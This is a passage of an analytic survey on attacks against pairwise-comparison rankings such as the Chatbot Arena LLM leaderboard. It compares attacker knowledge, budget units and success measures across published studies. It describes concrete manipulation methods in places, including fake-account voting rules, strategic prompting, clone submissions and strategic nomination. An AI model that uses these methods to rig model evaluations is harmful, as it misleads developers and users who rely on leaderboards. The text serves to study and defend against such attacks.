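The 2021 study by Ma and colleagues assumes that the attacker sees the comparisons and knows the ranking method. A "dynamic" attacker also knows the fitted scores, such as a dictator who oversees the count in an election. The study's example of a "static" attacker, who doesn't know the scores, is a firm that wants to spoil a rival shop's recommendations and can observe the comparisons behind them, but not the scores held only by the shop.

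However, as the 2022 study acknowledges, an attacker who has all the comparisons can compute the scores if the fitting algorithm is public. Keeping the scores secret therefore offers protection only if some of the data is also secret, or some detail of the procedure, such as the rule for discarding suspicious votes or the imaginary comparisons that some analysts add.

An attacker who sees only part of the data can use the same calculation to get an estimate. If the attacker sees a random half of the running example, the estimate of A's lead over B typically differs from the victim's figure by about 0.37. The lead is only 0.07, so the attacker may not know which of the two is ahead. With a random 90%, the typical error is about 0.12. The errors are much smaller on a leaderboard with many thousands of votes per model, unless the hidden votes differ systematically from the visible ones.

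An attacker who sees only the ranking has to invent plausible scores that match its order. Ma and colleagues argue that errors in these scores would not much affect the attacker's behaviour, but the errors do affect the attacker's estimate of the work involved. In the running example, the attacker sees the ranking A, B, C but cannot tell from it that swapping A and B takes one flip while swapping B and C takes six.

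On a live leaderboard, the attacker needs other kinds of knowledge too. Min and colleagues list four:

- the past votes, or only the public scores
- the identities of the two models in each new comparison
- the probabilities with which the website selects pairs
- the votes that other users cast during the attack

An attacker on the real Chatbot Arena is assumed to face the less favourable conditions. This attacker sees the public scores but not which model wrote each answer, does not know how the website selects pairs, and competes with other voters. The attacker in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* is also an outsider, but knows which models are on the website, can send them any question there, and can query each model directly elsewhere.

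An attacker can mount a rough attack using only public scores. Min and colleagues predict the effect of each possible vote with the chess-style Elo update, which needs only the current ratings of the two models being compared. They choose the vote that most improves the target's estimated chances of beating those two models. When the target is not in the comparison, this generally means voting against whichever model is closer to it in score. The rule can waste votes, because the closer model may already rank below the target.

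Fleisig and colleagues propose a rule that requires even less of the attacker, who votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. The attacker has to recognise only the target and never has to refit the model.

Yao and colleagues study an attacker who, unlike these outsiders, has full or nearly full knowledge. They describe their results as an upper bound, useful for finding weaknesses, and caution against reading them as a forecast of real attacks.

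### Changing stored results

In the 2021 study, Ma and colleagues keep a count for each possible result, one per ordered pair of items, so 10 items have 90 counts. Insertions, deletions and flips all change these counts. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who can write to the database, could make all three kinds of change.

Few attackers can change comparisons that have already been recorded. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to their group's earlier attacks in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*. In their example, an attacker examines a season's results on 17 October and finds that the best plan is to reverse matches played on 25 September and 2 October, but nobody can change a match that has finished. Similarly, no outsider can alter a ballot after the voter has cast it.

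The objection is strongest for sports results and paper ballots, which leave public or physical records. Even in sports, bribing a player to lose has the same effect as a flip, but the briber must choose the match in advance, without knowing the later results. Flips are also useful for checking a ranking that nobody has attacked. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use them to examine how the ranking would differ if a particular comparison had gone the other way.

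Deletions also happen for ordinary reasons. When a leaderboard drops a retired model, it may delete all of that model's comparisons. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this on about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. Removing the most influential model deleted 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. Whoever decides which old results to keep therefore has some influence over the ranking, even without falsifying anything.

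### Adding results while data arrive

In the 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, the attacker can only add comparisons. At each step the attacker sees some or all of the comparisons so far and may add a limited number of false ones, but can't change earlier results and doesn't know later ones. Ma and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to attack during collection than in storage, because collection goes on for a long time in places that nobody supervises closely, and because inventing a comparison takes less effort than checking where it came from.

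Fake accounts on a voting website fit this description. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempt to manipulate their leaderboard. A skilled attacker might still have gone unnoticed.

Studies also differ in how much of each new comparison the attacker controls. Oyarhoseini and colleagues consider three levels:

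- The attacker chooses the pair, and the item with the higher score always wins.
- The attacker chooses the pair, and the search weights each possible result by its Bradley-Terry probability.
- The attacker chooses both the pair and the winner.

On Chatbot Arena, the website selects the pair, and the voter chooses the result or abstains. An attacker can concentrate false votes on the target by abstaining whenever the target is absent, but this leaves many comparisons unused. A tournament organiser, by contrast, controls the pairings but not the results.

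Choosing the pairings gives an attacker little expected gain when the fitted model is accurate. Suppose that i beats j with exactly the probability p that the model gives. A win gives i a push of 1 − p and a loss gives it a push of −p, so to a first approximation the average effect is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. An organiser can therefore expect to gain only where real results depart from the model, for example where the target does unusually well against a particular opponent. The first level in the list avoids this limit because the favourite always wins, which would not happen in an honest series of close matches.

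### Controlling voters, items or questions

Some attackers control everything a voter submits, through bribery or fake accounts. In the 2022 study by Ma and colleagues, each voter gives at most one judgement on each pair, and the attacker can add judgements from existing voters or invented ones. A voter's judgements need not be consistent, so one person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranked ballot excludes such loops. Ten items form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion sets of pairwise judgements but only about 3.6 million complete ballots. An attack designed for separate comparisons may therefore be impossible to carry out with ranked ballots.

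An attacker can also change a ranking by adding items, without casting any false votes. Hays and colleagues study companies that submit clones, which are copies of the same model under different names. If two companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 50% chance of ranking first. If one of them submits its model twice, its chance rises to two thirds because it has two of the three equal models. They call this the lottery-ticket effect. They also mention a test in which two identical submissions to Arena finished several places apart, although their confidence intervals overlapped. If the competing models differ in quality, the advantage fades as votes accumulate and luck matters less.

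In the attack that Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination, the attacker deliberately adds an item to raise another item's rank. If one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the two are level. The attacker then adds C, and the ballots become A > C > B and B > A > C. A now leads with three pairwise wins, against two for B and one for C. Both voters are honest, and neither has changed their mind about A and B. The attacker needs permission to submit models and enough data on past results to find a suitable C. Limits on fake accounts would not stop this attack, because the attacker does not vote.

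Ordinary users can raise a model's ranking through their choice of questions. In what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting, a user repeatedly asks the kind of question that the target answers well, such as questions in Hungarian, and votes honestly for the better answer. The user does not need to identify either model. Suppose the target beats its only rival 80% of the time in Hungarian and 50% of the time otherwise. If 10% of the questions are in Hungarian, the target wins 53% overall and leads by 21 Elo points. If 30% are, it wins 59% and leads by 63 points. A website could look for an unusual number of questions in one language, but the user could choose a less obvious category, such as questions that require creativity or specialist knowledge.

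## How the budget is counted

A budget limits how much an attacker may change, and researchers have stated it in at least eight ways. The measured size of even the smallest attack depends on the unit. In the running example, flipping one of A's wins over B changes one of 60 comparisons, or 1.7%. It changes the win counts by a total of 2, because A loses a win and B gains one. It also corrupts one of the three links in the comparison graph, or 33%.

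### Counting changes to the record

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j in the honest data, as before, and w′ᵢⱼ the number after the attack. The L1 norm adds up the changes over all ordered pairs, and the budget is a whole number b:

Σ |w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ| ≤ b.

Ma and colleagues (2021) describe b as a limit on the number of malicious samples. That is accurate for insertions and deletions, which use 1 unit each, but a flip uses 2, so a budget of 100 allows at most 50 flips.

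Counting a flip the same as two added comparisons is reasonable when the items are evenly matched. With 2 units, an attacker on the running example can flip an A-over-B win, which puts B ahead by 0.070, or add two false wins for B over A, which puts B ahead by 0.065. The equivalence is poor for lopsided pairings. Two false wins for an item with a 5% chance of winning give it a combined push of 1.9, while a flip gives it a push of 1. The L1 norm also gives insertions and deletions equal weight, although most attackers can insert comparisons more easily than delete them.

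The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single count:

max |w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ| ≤ l.

Ma and colleagues impose this cap alongside the L1 limit because a drastic change to one pair's count could expose the attacker. On its own, the cap restricts very little. With l = 1, an attacker on the running example can flip one A-over-B win, one A-over-C win and one C-over-B win, which puts B ahead by 0.21. With 100 items, the same cap allows up to 9,900 units of L1 change. The cap also ignores how much data each pair has. Five false results would greatly change the record of a pair with ten comparisons but barely affect one with 10,000, so a cap proportional to each pair's count would better model what looks suspicious.

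The same study allows the poisoned data to contain at most (1 + κ)M comparisons, where M is the number in the honest data, and calls κ the maximum toxic dosage. The name is misleading, because flipping a comparison doesn't change the total. Even with κ = 0, the value in the study's main simulations, an attacker could flip every comparison without exceeding this limit.

### Percentages of all comparisons

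Yao and colleagues state the budget as a percentage of all comparisons. They test values from 0.01% to 0.1%, because 0.5% or 1% brought some data sets close to saturation in pilot runs. The same percentage can have different effects in different data sets. Flipping 0.1% of the comparisons moved the target by about 14 places in a data set with 100 items, but by about one place in a synthetic data set called BT-30.

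The number of items can explain part of such a difference. If all n items appear in equally many comparisons, each appears in 2/n of the total. An attacker who uses the whole 0.1% budget on the target's comparisons changes 5% of them when there are 100 items, but only 1.5% when there are 30.

The gaps between scores matter too. Suppose that every pair has equally many comparisons and all the scores are close together. The share of comparisons that an attacker must flip to close a gap g between two items is then about

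g / (4(n − 1)).

For a gap of 20 Elo points (g = 0.115), the attacker needs to flip 0.32% of the comparisons if there are 10 items and 0.029% if there are 100. The first percentage is eleven times the second, but with 10,000 comparisons per item the two attacks need almost the same number of flips, 160 out of 50,000 and 145 out of 500,000.

The formula does not include the number of comparisons per item. With only 100 comparisons per item, the same percentages amount to one or two flips. A percentage therefore does not indicate the attacker's effort unless the study also reports the size of the data set.

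The budget also gives little idea of the effect to expect unless the study reports the score gaps between items. If a dozen items are within 20 points above the target, about twice as many flips, spread over many opponents, will move the target past all of them. If the next item is 200 points ahead, the same flips won't change the target's rank.

A study that reports inserted comparisons as a percentage has to state whether it means a percentage of the original data or of the final data. The running example has 60 original comparisons, so 60 false ones equal 100% of the original data and 50% of the final data.

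### Percentages of voters

Some attackers control people or accounts rather than individual comparisons. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, assumes K voters, F of them malicious, and states the budget as F/K. The malicious voters can coordinate, and they know the honest votes, the true scores and the ranking method. Every voter, honest or malicious, always gives the same answer for the same pair, so asking a voter about a pair again provides no new information.

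A budget counted in voters is easy to convert to comparisons when every voter supplies the same number of them. In the sushi survey that Datar and colleagues use, each of 5,000 people ranked 10 kinds of sushi, which gives 45 comparisons per person. One percent of the voters is 50 people, who supply 2,250 of the 225,000 comparisons, also 1%.

In real elections, the number of comparisons per ballot can vary. The "Dublin election" data used by Ma and colleagues come from county Meath, next to Dublin, where 64,081 people voted in 2002. A complete ranking of the 14 candidates would produce 91 comparisons, but many voters ranked only some of them, and the data contain 652,817 comparisons, about ten per vote. If the conversion had placed unranked candidates below ranked ones, even a ballot with one name would have produced 13 comparisons, which is more than the average, so the conversion must have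 left out unranked candidates. A ballot with five names then produces 10 comparisons, and a ballot with one name produces none.

One percent of these voters is 641 people. If they are typical, they supply about 6,530 comparisons, or 1% of the total. If an attacker has them all submit complete ballots instead, they supply 58,331 comparisons, or 8.3% of the enlarged data set.

Controlling 1% of the voters gives an attacker less freedom than choosing any 1% of the comparisons, even when the totals match. Each ballot contains at most one comparison between the favourite and its main rival, so 641 voters can change at most 641 of those comparisons. An attacker who can choose any comparisons could make all 6,528 changes to that pair. The average pair has 7,174 comparisons, so this would reverse about 91% of them.

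A ballot cannot contain loops, so an attacker cannot reverse only the comparison between the first and last candidates on a complete ballot. With 14 candidates, moving the last one to the top reverses its comparisons with all 13 others.

### Shares of links at each item

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, count links of the comparison graph. Each link summarises L comparisons between two items by the share that one of them won. For every item u, the attacker must satisfy

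(links at u that the attacker alters, invents or deletes) ≤ γ × (honest links at u).

The attacker can give a corrupted link any value. This budget suits cases where one compromised source supplies all the results for a pair. Datar and colleagues object that in practice a pair is unlikely to be completely corrupted or completely clean, because both honest and malicious voters may judge it.

Each changed link counts once against the budget, however many of its comparisons change. In the running example, flipping one of the 20 comparisons between A and B uses as much of the budget as flipping all 20. A and B have two links each, so even a single flip requires γ to be at least 50%.

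Datar and colleagues convert between voter and link budgets by counting a link as corrupted if any malicious voter contributed to it. If 1% of voters are malicious and each link summarises the votes of k randomly chosen people, the expected share of corrupted links is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 18% with 20 votes per link and 63% with 100, the number per pair in their synthetic tests. Most votes on the affected links are still honest, so the conversion makes the same attack look far larger. It also makes a guarantee stated in links look weak when restated in voters.

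A cap on corruption at each item can also fail to prevent an attack on a weak point in the graph. Suppose that 100 items form two groups of 50. Every pair within a group is linked, and each item is also linked to one item in the other group, so 50 of the graph's 2,500 links run between the groups. An attacker who corrupts 26 of those 50 controls most of the evidence about which group is stronger, but has corrupted at most 2% of the links at any item and about 1% of all links.

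Agarwal and colleagues use a similar example to show that a very low cap may give no protection. They also find places in two real data sets, of GIF and YouTube comparisons, where one corrupted link could make the true scores impossible to identify.

### Distances between distributions

Whole-number budgets make it hard to compute the best attack. Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the data by the share of comparisons with each possible result, and let the attacker choose any new shares within a distance α of the original ones. They measure this distance differently for each of their two attacks.

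For the attacker who knows the fitted scores, they use the χ² divergence. If pᵢⱼ is the honest share of "i beats j" results and qᵢⱼ the share after the attack, the limit on the shares is

½ Σ (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² / pᵢⱼ ≤ α.

In the running example, one flip between A and B uses 0.0017 of this budget. One flip between B and C uses 0.0020, because C has only six wins over B and changing a rare result uses more of the budget. Two flips of the same kind use four times as much as one. If a result has never occurred, adding even one instance makes the divergence infinite. If the data doubles and the shares stay the same, each flip uses a quarter as much.

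The table compares four attacks on the running example. The squared-changes column gives Σ (w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ)², the sum that Ma and colleagues (2022) try to keep small in their attack on HodgeRank.

| Change to the data | L1 | L∞ | Share of comparisons | Squared changes | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one "B beats A" | 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Flip one A-over-B win | 2 | 1 | 1.7% | 2 | 0.0017 |
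| Flip two A-over-C wins | 4 | 2 | 3.3% | 8 | 0.0073 |
| Flip one win in each pair | 6 | 1 | 5.0% | 6 | 0.0055 |

The last attack is larger than the one above it in L1 change and as a share of comparisons, but smaller in the other three units. A χ² budget therefore gives an attacker a reason to spread changes over many pairs, while an L1 budget does not.

For the attacker who doesn't know the scores, the study uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. With the study's choice of effort, it is the root-mean-square change in the shares:

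√[ Σ (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² / (n(n − 1)) ] ≤ α.

One flip in the running example gives a distance of 0.0096. However, the study's attack formulas correspond to a limit on the square of this distance, under which one flip uses only 0.00009. To convert α into votes, a reader has to know whether it limits the distance or its square.

The number of items makes an even larger difference. Suppose that every pair has equally many comparisons and the better item always wins. Reversing every comparison then gives a squared distance of about 0.0005 with 10 items, and 0.00000004 with 100. If α limits the squared distance, even the smallest radius tested in the study, 0.000001, would let the attacker reverse every comparison among 100 items. In the simulations, a radius of 0.00001 had no effect on a ranking of 10 items but almost reversed a ranking of 100.

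A small radius can therefore mean a very large attack. In one simulation whose honest data contained no false comparisons, false comparisons outnumbered true ones once α reached 0.001. The study plots the changed counts for three radii on simulated data, which allows a rough conversion, but its tables for the human-age, election and sushi data give only α.

The "Budget" column in those tables also mixes units, so equal numbers in it do not represent equal budgets. It lists a Wasserstein radius for one attack, a χ² radius for another, and "0.05/0.05" for random changes, meaning that the attacker adds 5% and deletes 5% of the comparisons.

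### Costs and unlimited attacks

A researcher can also give each change a cost and let the attacker minimise the total. Ma and colleagues (2021) define such a cost function before replacing it with a radius. Minimising cost alone is pointless, because the cheapest attack is to change nothing. The cost has to accompany a required outcome, or enter the objective as a penalty:

maximise (damage to the ranking) − λ × (cost of the changes).

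The parameter λ sets how much damage justifies one more unit of cost. The calculation then determines the number of changes, which the study must report to allow a fair comparison with other attacks.

Ma and colleagues (2022) require an outcome and set no limit on the changes. They acknowledge that this favours the attacker and leave attacks with a limited budget as an open question. In their attack on HodgeRank, they do try to keep the changes small by looking for the data set with the smallest sum of squared changes among all those that produce the desired scores. Changing one count by 2 adds as much to this sum as changing four counts by 1, so the objective also favours spreading changes out.

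The solution may still be larger than the attacker needs, because the attack requires exact scores. The target takes the leader's score, and each item that was above it drops to the score of the next item down. Putting C first this way in the running example takes 11 flips, because C must reach A's 24 wins. Seven flips are enough for C to tie for first, with all three items at 20 wins.

An attacker who can rewrite all the data can produce almost any ranking, so success without a limit on changes is weak evidence that a ranking is fragile. It matters more how much of the data the attacker changed. The 2022 study calculates the L1 change and gives competing attacks the same number of changes, but its table of results for the Dublin election does not list that number.

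For one simulated attack, the study reports a correlation of 0.999 between the counts before and after the attack, and concludes that the manipulation was minor. Correlation is a poor measure of budget. In the running example, flipping one A-over-B win changes the winner but lowers the correlation only to 0.98. Duplicating every comparison adds 60 comparisons, yet the correlation is exactly 1.

### Votes and encounters

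When a website chooses the pairs, the number of false votes understates the attacker's work. If a leaderboard picks pairs uniformly at random from 129 models, the number in the simulations by Min and colleagues, the target appears in 2 of every 129 comparisons, or 1.6%. An attacker who wants to cast 100 votes on the target therefore needs 6,450 comparisons on average.

Waiting for one particular pair takes much longer. With 129 models there are 8,256 pairs, so 100 votes between the target and its closest rival would take more than 800,000 encounters. An attack that also uses comparisons without the target can therefore need fewer encounters, even if each of its votes has less effect. The attacker also needs fewer encounters if the website shows the target more often than other models.

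The number of votes determines how far the scores move, while the number of encounters determines how long the attack takes and how much activity the website could notice. Imperfect recognition increases the number of encounters needed. An attacker who recognises the target in nine of every ten appearances needs about 7,200 encounters to cast the same 100 votes.

### Voters with different prices

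All the budgets above that count voters or votes charge the same for each one. Researchers in computational social choice, the study of voting rules as computing problems, have long considered attackers who pay different amounts to different voters. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (2009), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra give the briber a sum of money B and let each voter have a price:

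Σ over bribed voters of (the voter's price) ≤ B.

A bribed voter submits whatever ballot the briber wants. If every voter's price is 1, as in the work of Datar and colleagues, the budget is the number of voters the briber can bribe. If prices differ, the cheapest attack may not be the one that changes the fewest ballots, because a committed supporter of the rival might cost more to bribe than ten people who hardly care.

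The unit of payment also affects how hard it is to find the best attack. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, a fast algorithm can find the cheapest bribery if voters have different prices or if their votes have different weights. If both prices and weights differ, the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, the problem is NP-complete if the briber pays for each voter, but easy if the briber pays for each approval added or removed.

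*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) links ballots to comparisons by charging the briber for each swap of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot. The price can depend on the voter and on the two candidates. Each swap reverses exactly one comparison and leaves the ballot a valid order. Moving the last of 14 candidates to first place takes 13 swaps, which counts as one voter, 13 flips or 26 units of L1 change, depending on the measure.

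Ma and colleagues (2021) suggest that poisoning can overcome the computational barriers to manipulating some elections, because the attacker controls all the votes. Much of their method's speed comes from allowing fractional shares and rounding them at the end. The resulting counts may not correspond to any set of valid ballots, as a real election would require them to.

Prices also suit fake accounts, which may be expensive to create but cheap to reuse. Suppose an account costs $1 and each vote costs one cent in labour. Casting 500 votes then costs $15 from 10 accounts and $505 from 500 accounts. The L1 change is 500 in both cases, but a website could more easily notice 10 accounts with 50 votes each than 500 accounts with one vote each.

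## How success is measured

In the running example, flipping one of A's wins over B changes the order from A, B, C to B, A, C. If the attacker wanted exactly that order, some measures show complete success, others show a partial change, and one shows no change.

| Measure | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau distance from the honest ranking | 0 of 3 pairs | 1 of 3 pairs |
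| Kendall tau coefficient with the honest ranking | 1 | 1/3 |
| Kendall tau coefficient with the attacker's target ranking | 1/3 | 1 |
| B's place | 2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank of B | 1/2 | 1 |
| Top-2 precision, counting shared members | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 precision, counting exact places | 1 | 0 |
| NDCG at 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B's lead over A, in Elo points | −12 | +12 |

### Agreement between whole rankings

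The Kendall tau distance is the number or share of pairs that two rankings order differently. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The Kendall tau coefficient contains the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

coefficient = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / (all pairs) = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs reversed).

One reversed pair out of three gives 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

Papers do not always label the Kendall τ coefficient and the Kendall τ distance correctly. Ma and colleagues (2021) give the formula for the coefficient but call it the "Kendall τ distance", so a value of 1 in their tables means perfect agreement. Ma and colleagues (2022) describe the numerator of the same formula as the number of "different pairs", but it is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs.

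### The target and the top places

The rank shift is the number of places the target moves, which is one in the example. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by an item's place. A rise from second to first adds 0.5 to it, while a rise from 92nd to 82nd adds only 0.001. Reciprocal rank therefore suits an attacker who wants first place, but it hardly changes when the target moves between lower places.

Top-k precision is the share of the top k places that match a reference ranking, counting either all items that appear in both top-k lists or only those in exactly the same place in both. Ma and colleagues (2021) don't specify which definition they use, but their figures fit only the stricter one. On their human-age data, for which volunteers judged which of two photographed people was older, the ranking fitted to unmanipulated data has a top-10 precision of 0. Its reciprocal rank of 0.33 means that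 the photograph ranked first in the reference came third, so the two top-10 lists share at least one photograph, and the looser definition would give a precision of at least 0.1.

NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for good items near the top. Each item has a gain, and the measure divides that gain by a number that grows with the item's place s:

DCG at k = Σ for s = 1 to k of [ (gain of the item in place s) / log₂(s + 1) ].

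NDCG is this sum divided by its value for the reference ranking. With gains of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the order B, A, C has a sum of 1 + 2/1.585 = 2.26. The honest reference order, A, B, C, has a sum of 2.63, so the NDCG of B, A, C is 2.26/2.63 = 0.86.

NDCG depends on which gains and divisor are chosen. The values in the 2021 study are consistent with a gain of 1 for an item in exactly the right place, a gain of 0 for any other item, and a divisor of log₂(s + 2). With these choices, the NDCG at 2 after the flip is 0 instead of 0.86.

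### Scores, success rates and smallest budgets

A change in score can show an attacker's progress before the ranking changes. The gap between the target and a named rival is better to report than the target's own score, which depends on the convention used to fix the scale. In the example, the gap changes by 24 Elo points.

A success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. Suppose an attacker tries five times to put a target first, and the target finishes first three times, second once and tenth once. The success rate is 60%, the average reciprocal rank is 0.72 and the average place is 3. An attack that always puts the target second has a better average place but a success rate of zero.

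The smallest successful budget is the fewest changes needed to reach a given goal. In the example, it is one flip. Huang and colleagues use this measure when they report that deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changes the top model in a Chatbot Arena data set.

Except on tiny data sets, such a number is an upper bound, because the search may have missed a smaller set of changes. It also depends on details of the stopping rule:

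- Oyarhoseini and colleagues stop when the gap reaches zero, which counts a tie as success.
- *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recalculates the ranking after every 1,000 interactions. The attacker casts about 16 votes in that time, so each reported minimum can be too high by about that many.
- Oyarhoseini and colleagues also stop at 5% of the data and label a ranking "robust" if nothing has changed by then. A ranking that falls at 6% gets the same label as one that would withstand 40%.

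### Three reference rankings

Studies use the Kendall tau coefficient to compare the ranking after an attack with the true ranking, the ranking fitted before the attack, or the attacker's target ranking. A coefficient of 0.9 with the target ranking means that the attack nearly succeeded, while the same value with either of the other two means that it did little damage.

Reciprocal rank has the same ambiguity. The 2021 study by Ma and colleagues computes it for the item that truly belongs in first place, so a low value means the attack succeeded. Their 2022 study computes it for the item the attacker wants to put first, so a high value means success.

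Researchers know the true ranking in simulations, and sometimes from outside information such as people's ages. It is the right reference for judging whether an attack made a ranking less accurate. However, honest data also contain errors, and an attack can correct some by accident. On the age data, the ranking fitted to honest data has a coefficient of only 0.69 with the true order.

The "true" ranking can also be debatable. For the Dublin election data, Ma and colleagues base it on the number of first-preference votes, which amounts to a different voting rule. Even before any attack, the pairwise fit has a coefficient of 0.47 with this ranking and puts the candidate with the most first preferences 13th out of 14. Much of this disagreement may come from the difference between the rules.

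Oyarhoseini and colleagues measure success by comparing the rankings fitted before and after an attack. This comparison isolates the attack's effect and works on any data set, but it can't distinguish damage from improvement, because correcting an honest error lowers the coefficient just as much as introducing an error.

**The target ranking.** This is the natural reference for a targeted attack, but the coefficient can be high before the attack starts. Ma and colleagues (2022) build their target rankings by moving one item to the front and leaving the others in order. If that item started in place t, the honest ranking already has a coefficient with the target ranking of

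1 − 4(t − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With 10 items and a target that starts second, an attacker who does nothing scores 0.96. An attack that scores 0.90 has therefore moved the ranking further from the attacker's goal, even though 0.90 looks good on its own.

### When the measures disagree

One entry in the 2022 study's results for the age data has a reciprocal rank of 1.00 and a coefficient of 0.20. The chosen photograph came first, as the attacker wanted, but 174 of the 435 pairs were in the wrong order relative to the target ranking. An unattacked ranking would have at most 29 pairs out of order and a coefficient of at least about 0.87. The result is a complete success for an attacker who cares only about first place, but a bad failure for one who wants the rest of the list to look normal.

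An attack on the Dublin data has the opposite pattern. Its coefficient with the target ranking is 0.91, but the chosen candidate came third, for a reciprocal rank of 0.33. The study's label for this target could mean the candidate in second place or the one second from last. If the candidate started second, doing nothing would have given a coefficient of 0.98 and a reciprocal rank of 0.5, both better than the attack achieved. If the candidate started second from last, the attack raised the coefficient from 0.74 and moved the candidate up ten places. The starting values would show which happened.

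Measures of success can also conflict for untargeted attacks. In the 2021 study by Ma and colleagues, one attack on the Dublin data raised the rank correlation with the reference ranking from 0.47 to 0.58, which suggests an improvement. The same attack lowered top-5 precision from 0.4 to 0, which suggests that all five leading candidates left the top five. That would have required at least 25 reversed pairs, but a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to only 19. Some of the leading candidates must therefore have stayed in the top five in different places, and the precision score overstated the damage because it counted only exact places.

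#### Equal weight for every pair

The Kendall tau coefficient gives every pair the same weight. In the running example, swapping A and B changes the winner and swapping B and C does not, but the coefficient is 1/3 in both cases. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 study that the measure does not account for the importance of the top items.

On a long list, a change of winner barely lowers Kendall's tau. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three flips to change first place in a Chatbot Arena data set with 64 models. Swapping the top two models reverses one of 2,016 pairs and leaves tau at 0.999. When they chose 30 flips specifically to lower tau, it fell only to about 0.985, which corresponds to about 15 reversed pairs.

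Weighted versions make some pairs count for more. One simple rule gives each pair a weight of 1/p, where p is the place of its higher item in the reference ranking. In the running example, A's two pairs each have a weight of 1, and the pair B and C has a weight of 1/2. Swapping A and B lowers the coefficient to 0.2, while swapping B and C lowers it only to 0.6. With 64 items, though, swapping the top two still leaves the coefficient at 0.992. An attacker or defender who cares mainly about the winner should measure directly whether the winner changes.

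#### Places of unequal size

Rank shift gives every place equal weight, although the gaps between neighbouring scores vary. In the running example, B is 12 Elo points below the next score and needs one flip to rise a place, while C is 121 points below and needs six. Where many scores are close together, a small change in the target's score can therefore produce a large rank shift.

The number of votes needed to move a model by one place can vary widely. In the simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving one model from fourth place to fifth took 163 votes, while moving another from third to fourth took 3,125, partly because the second model started with four times as many votes. For the model in first place, 1,315 votes were enough to reach either fourth or fifth place, so the drop from fourth to fifth took no additional votes at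 the simulation's resolution. A study that reports a rank shift should also report the change in score and the score gaps around the target.

#### Combined scores

Averaging several measures can hide large differences in one of them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues give each data set an overall robustness score, the average of three numbers: the share of the permitted budget needed to change first place, the final Kendall tau coefficient, and the share of the original uncertainty that remains after an attack that targets it. Chatbot Arena scores 0.656 and MT-Bench, a smaller data set with votes from expert judges, scores 0.662, even though changing first place took flipping 0.005% of the comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 1.37% in MT-Bench.

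The uncertainty component is also hard to interpret as robustness, because it falls when added votes make the scores more precise, and most users of a ranking would welcome more precise scores.

### Movement within the confidence intervals

The 95% confidence interval for A's small lead over B runs from about −115 to 139 Elo points, so the lead was never well established. Whether an attack that swaps A and B has succeeded depends on the attacker's goal.

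The swap is a success for a company that wants to advertise first place, because customers see the published order. It is very weak evidence that the attacker overturned a well-supported result, because a few more honest votes might have produced the same swap.

Min and colleagues show this ordinary movement in a simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. When they added honest votes without any attack, one of the four models they followed rose by one place, another fell by one place, and two kept their ranks. An attack that voted only in comparisons involving the target also raised the first model by one place, the same gain as with the honest votes. The same attack left the second model one place above its starting rank, which was two places higher than it ended with the honest votes. Comparing only with the starting rank would therefore understate the attack's effect on the second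 model by one place.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues test a stricter definition of success. For item j to overtake item i, the whole of j's confidence interval must lie above the whole of i's:

θⱼ − 1.96 × SEⱼ > θᵢ + 1.96 × SEᵢ,

where SE is the standard error of each score. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, an ordinary swap took one flip or two deletions. The stricter version took 12 flips or 19 deletions.

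Across the study's seven data sets, the stricter criterion required about 13 times as many flips on average. For deletions, the average ratio was 32 across the six data sets where the attack succeeded within the 5% limit. In each data set, the researchers chose the boundary where the criterion was already closest to being met, so other boundaries would probably take more changes. Still, 12 flips among 57,477 votes is a very small attack.

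Requiring separate intervals is stricter than testing whether the difference between two scores is significant. If the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, separate intervals require a gap of 3.92 standard errors, while a test of the difference requires 2.77. In the running example, the two criteria need similar numbers of flipped A-over-B wins:

| Definition of success for B | Flips needed |
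|---|---|
| B's score is higher than A's | 1 |
| B's lead over A is significant at the 95% level | 6 |
| The 95% intervals for A and B do not overlap, with scores that sum to zero | 7 |

The last figure depends on the scoring convention. If the analyst fixes C's score at zero instead, the individual intervals become wider and still overlap after ten flips. The interval for the difference between A and B is the same under both conventions, so it is the better basis for a test.

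Both kinds of success are worth reporting. The number of changes needed to reorder the published list measures the attacker's opportunity, and the number needed to produce a significant reversal measures how much evidence the attacker had to overcome.

### What makes two results comparable

Measuring an attack's success requires a control without an attack, as the simulation by Min and colleagues shows, and a baseline that makes the same number of changes by a simple method. Ma and colleagues (2022) use several such baselines. One makes random changes, and another adds comparisons that agree with the target ranking and removes those that disagree. The second is the harder test, since almost any purposeful attack should beat random changes.

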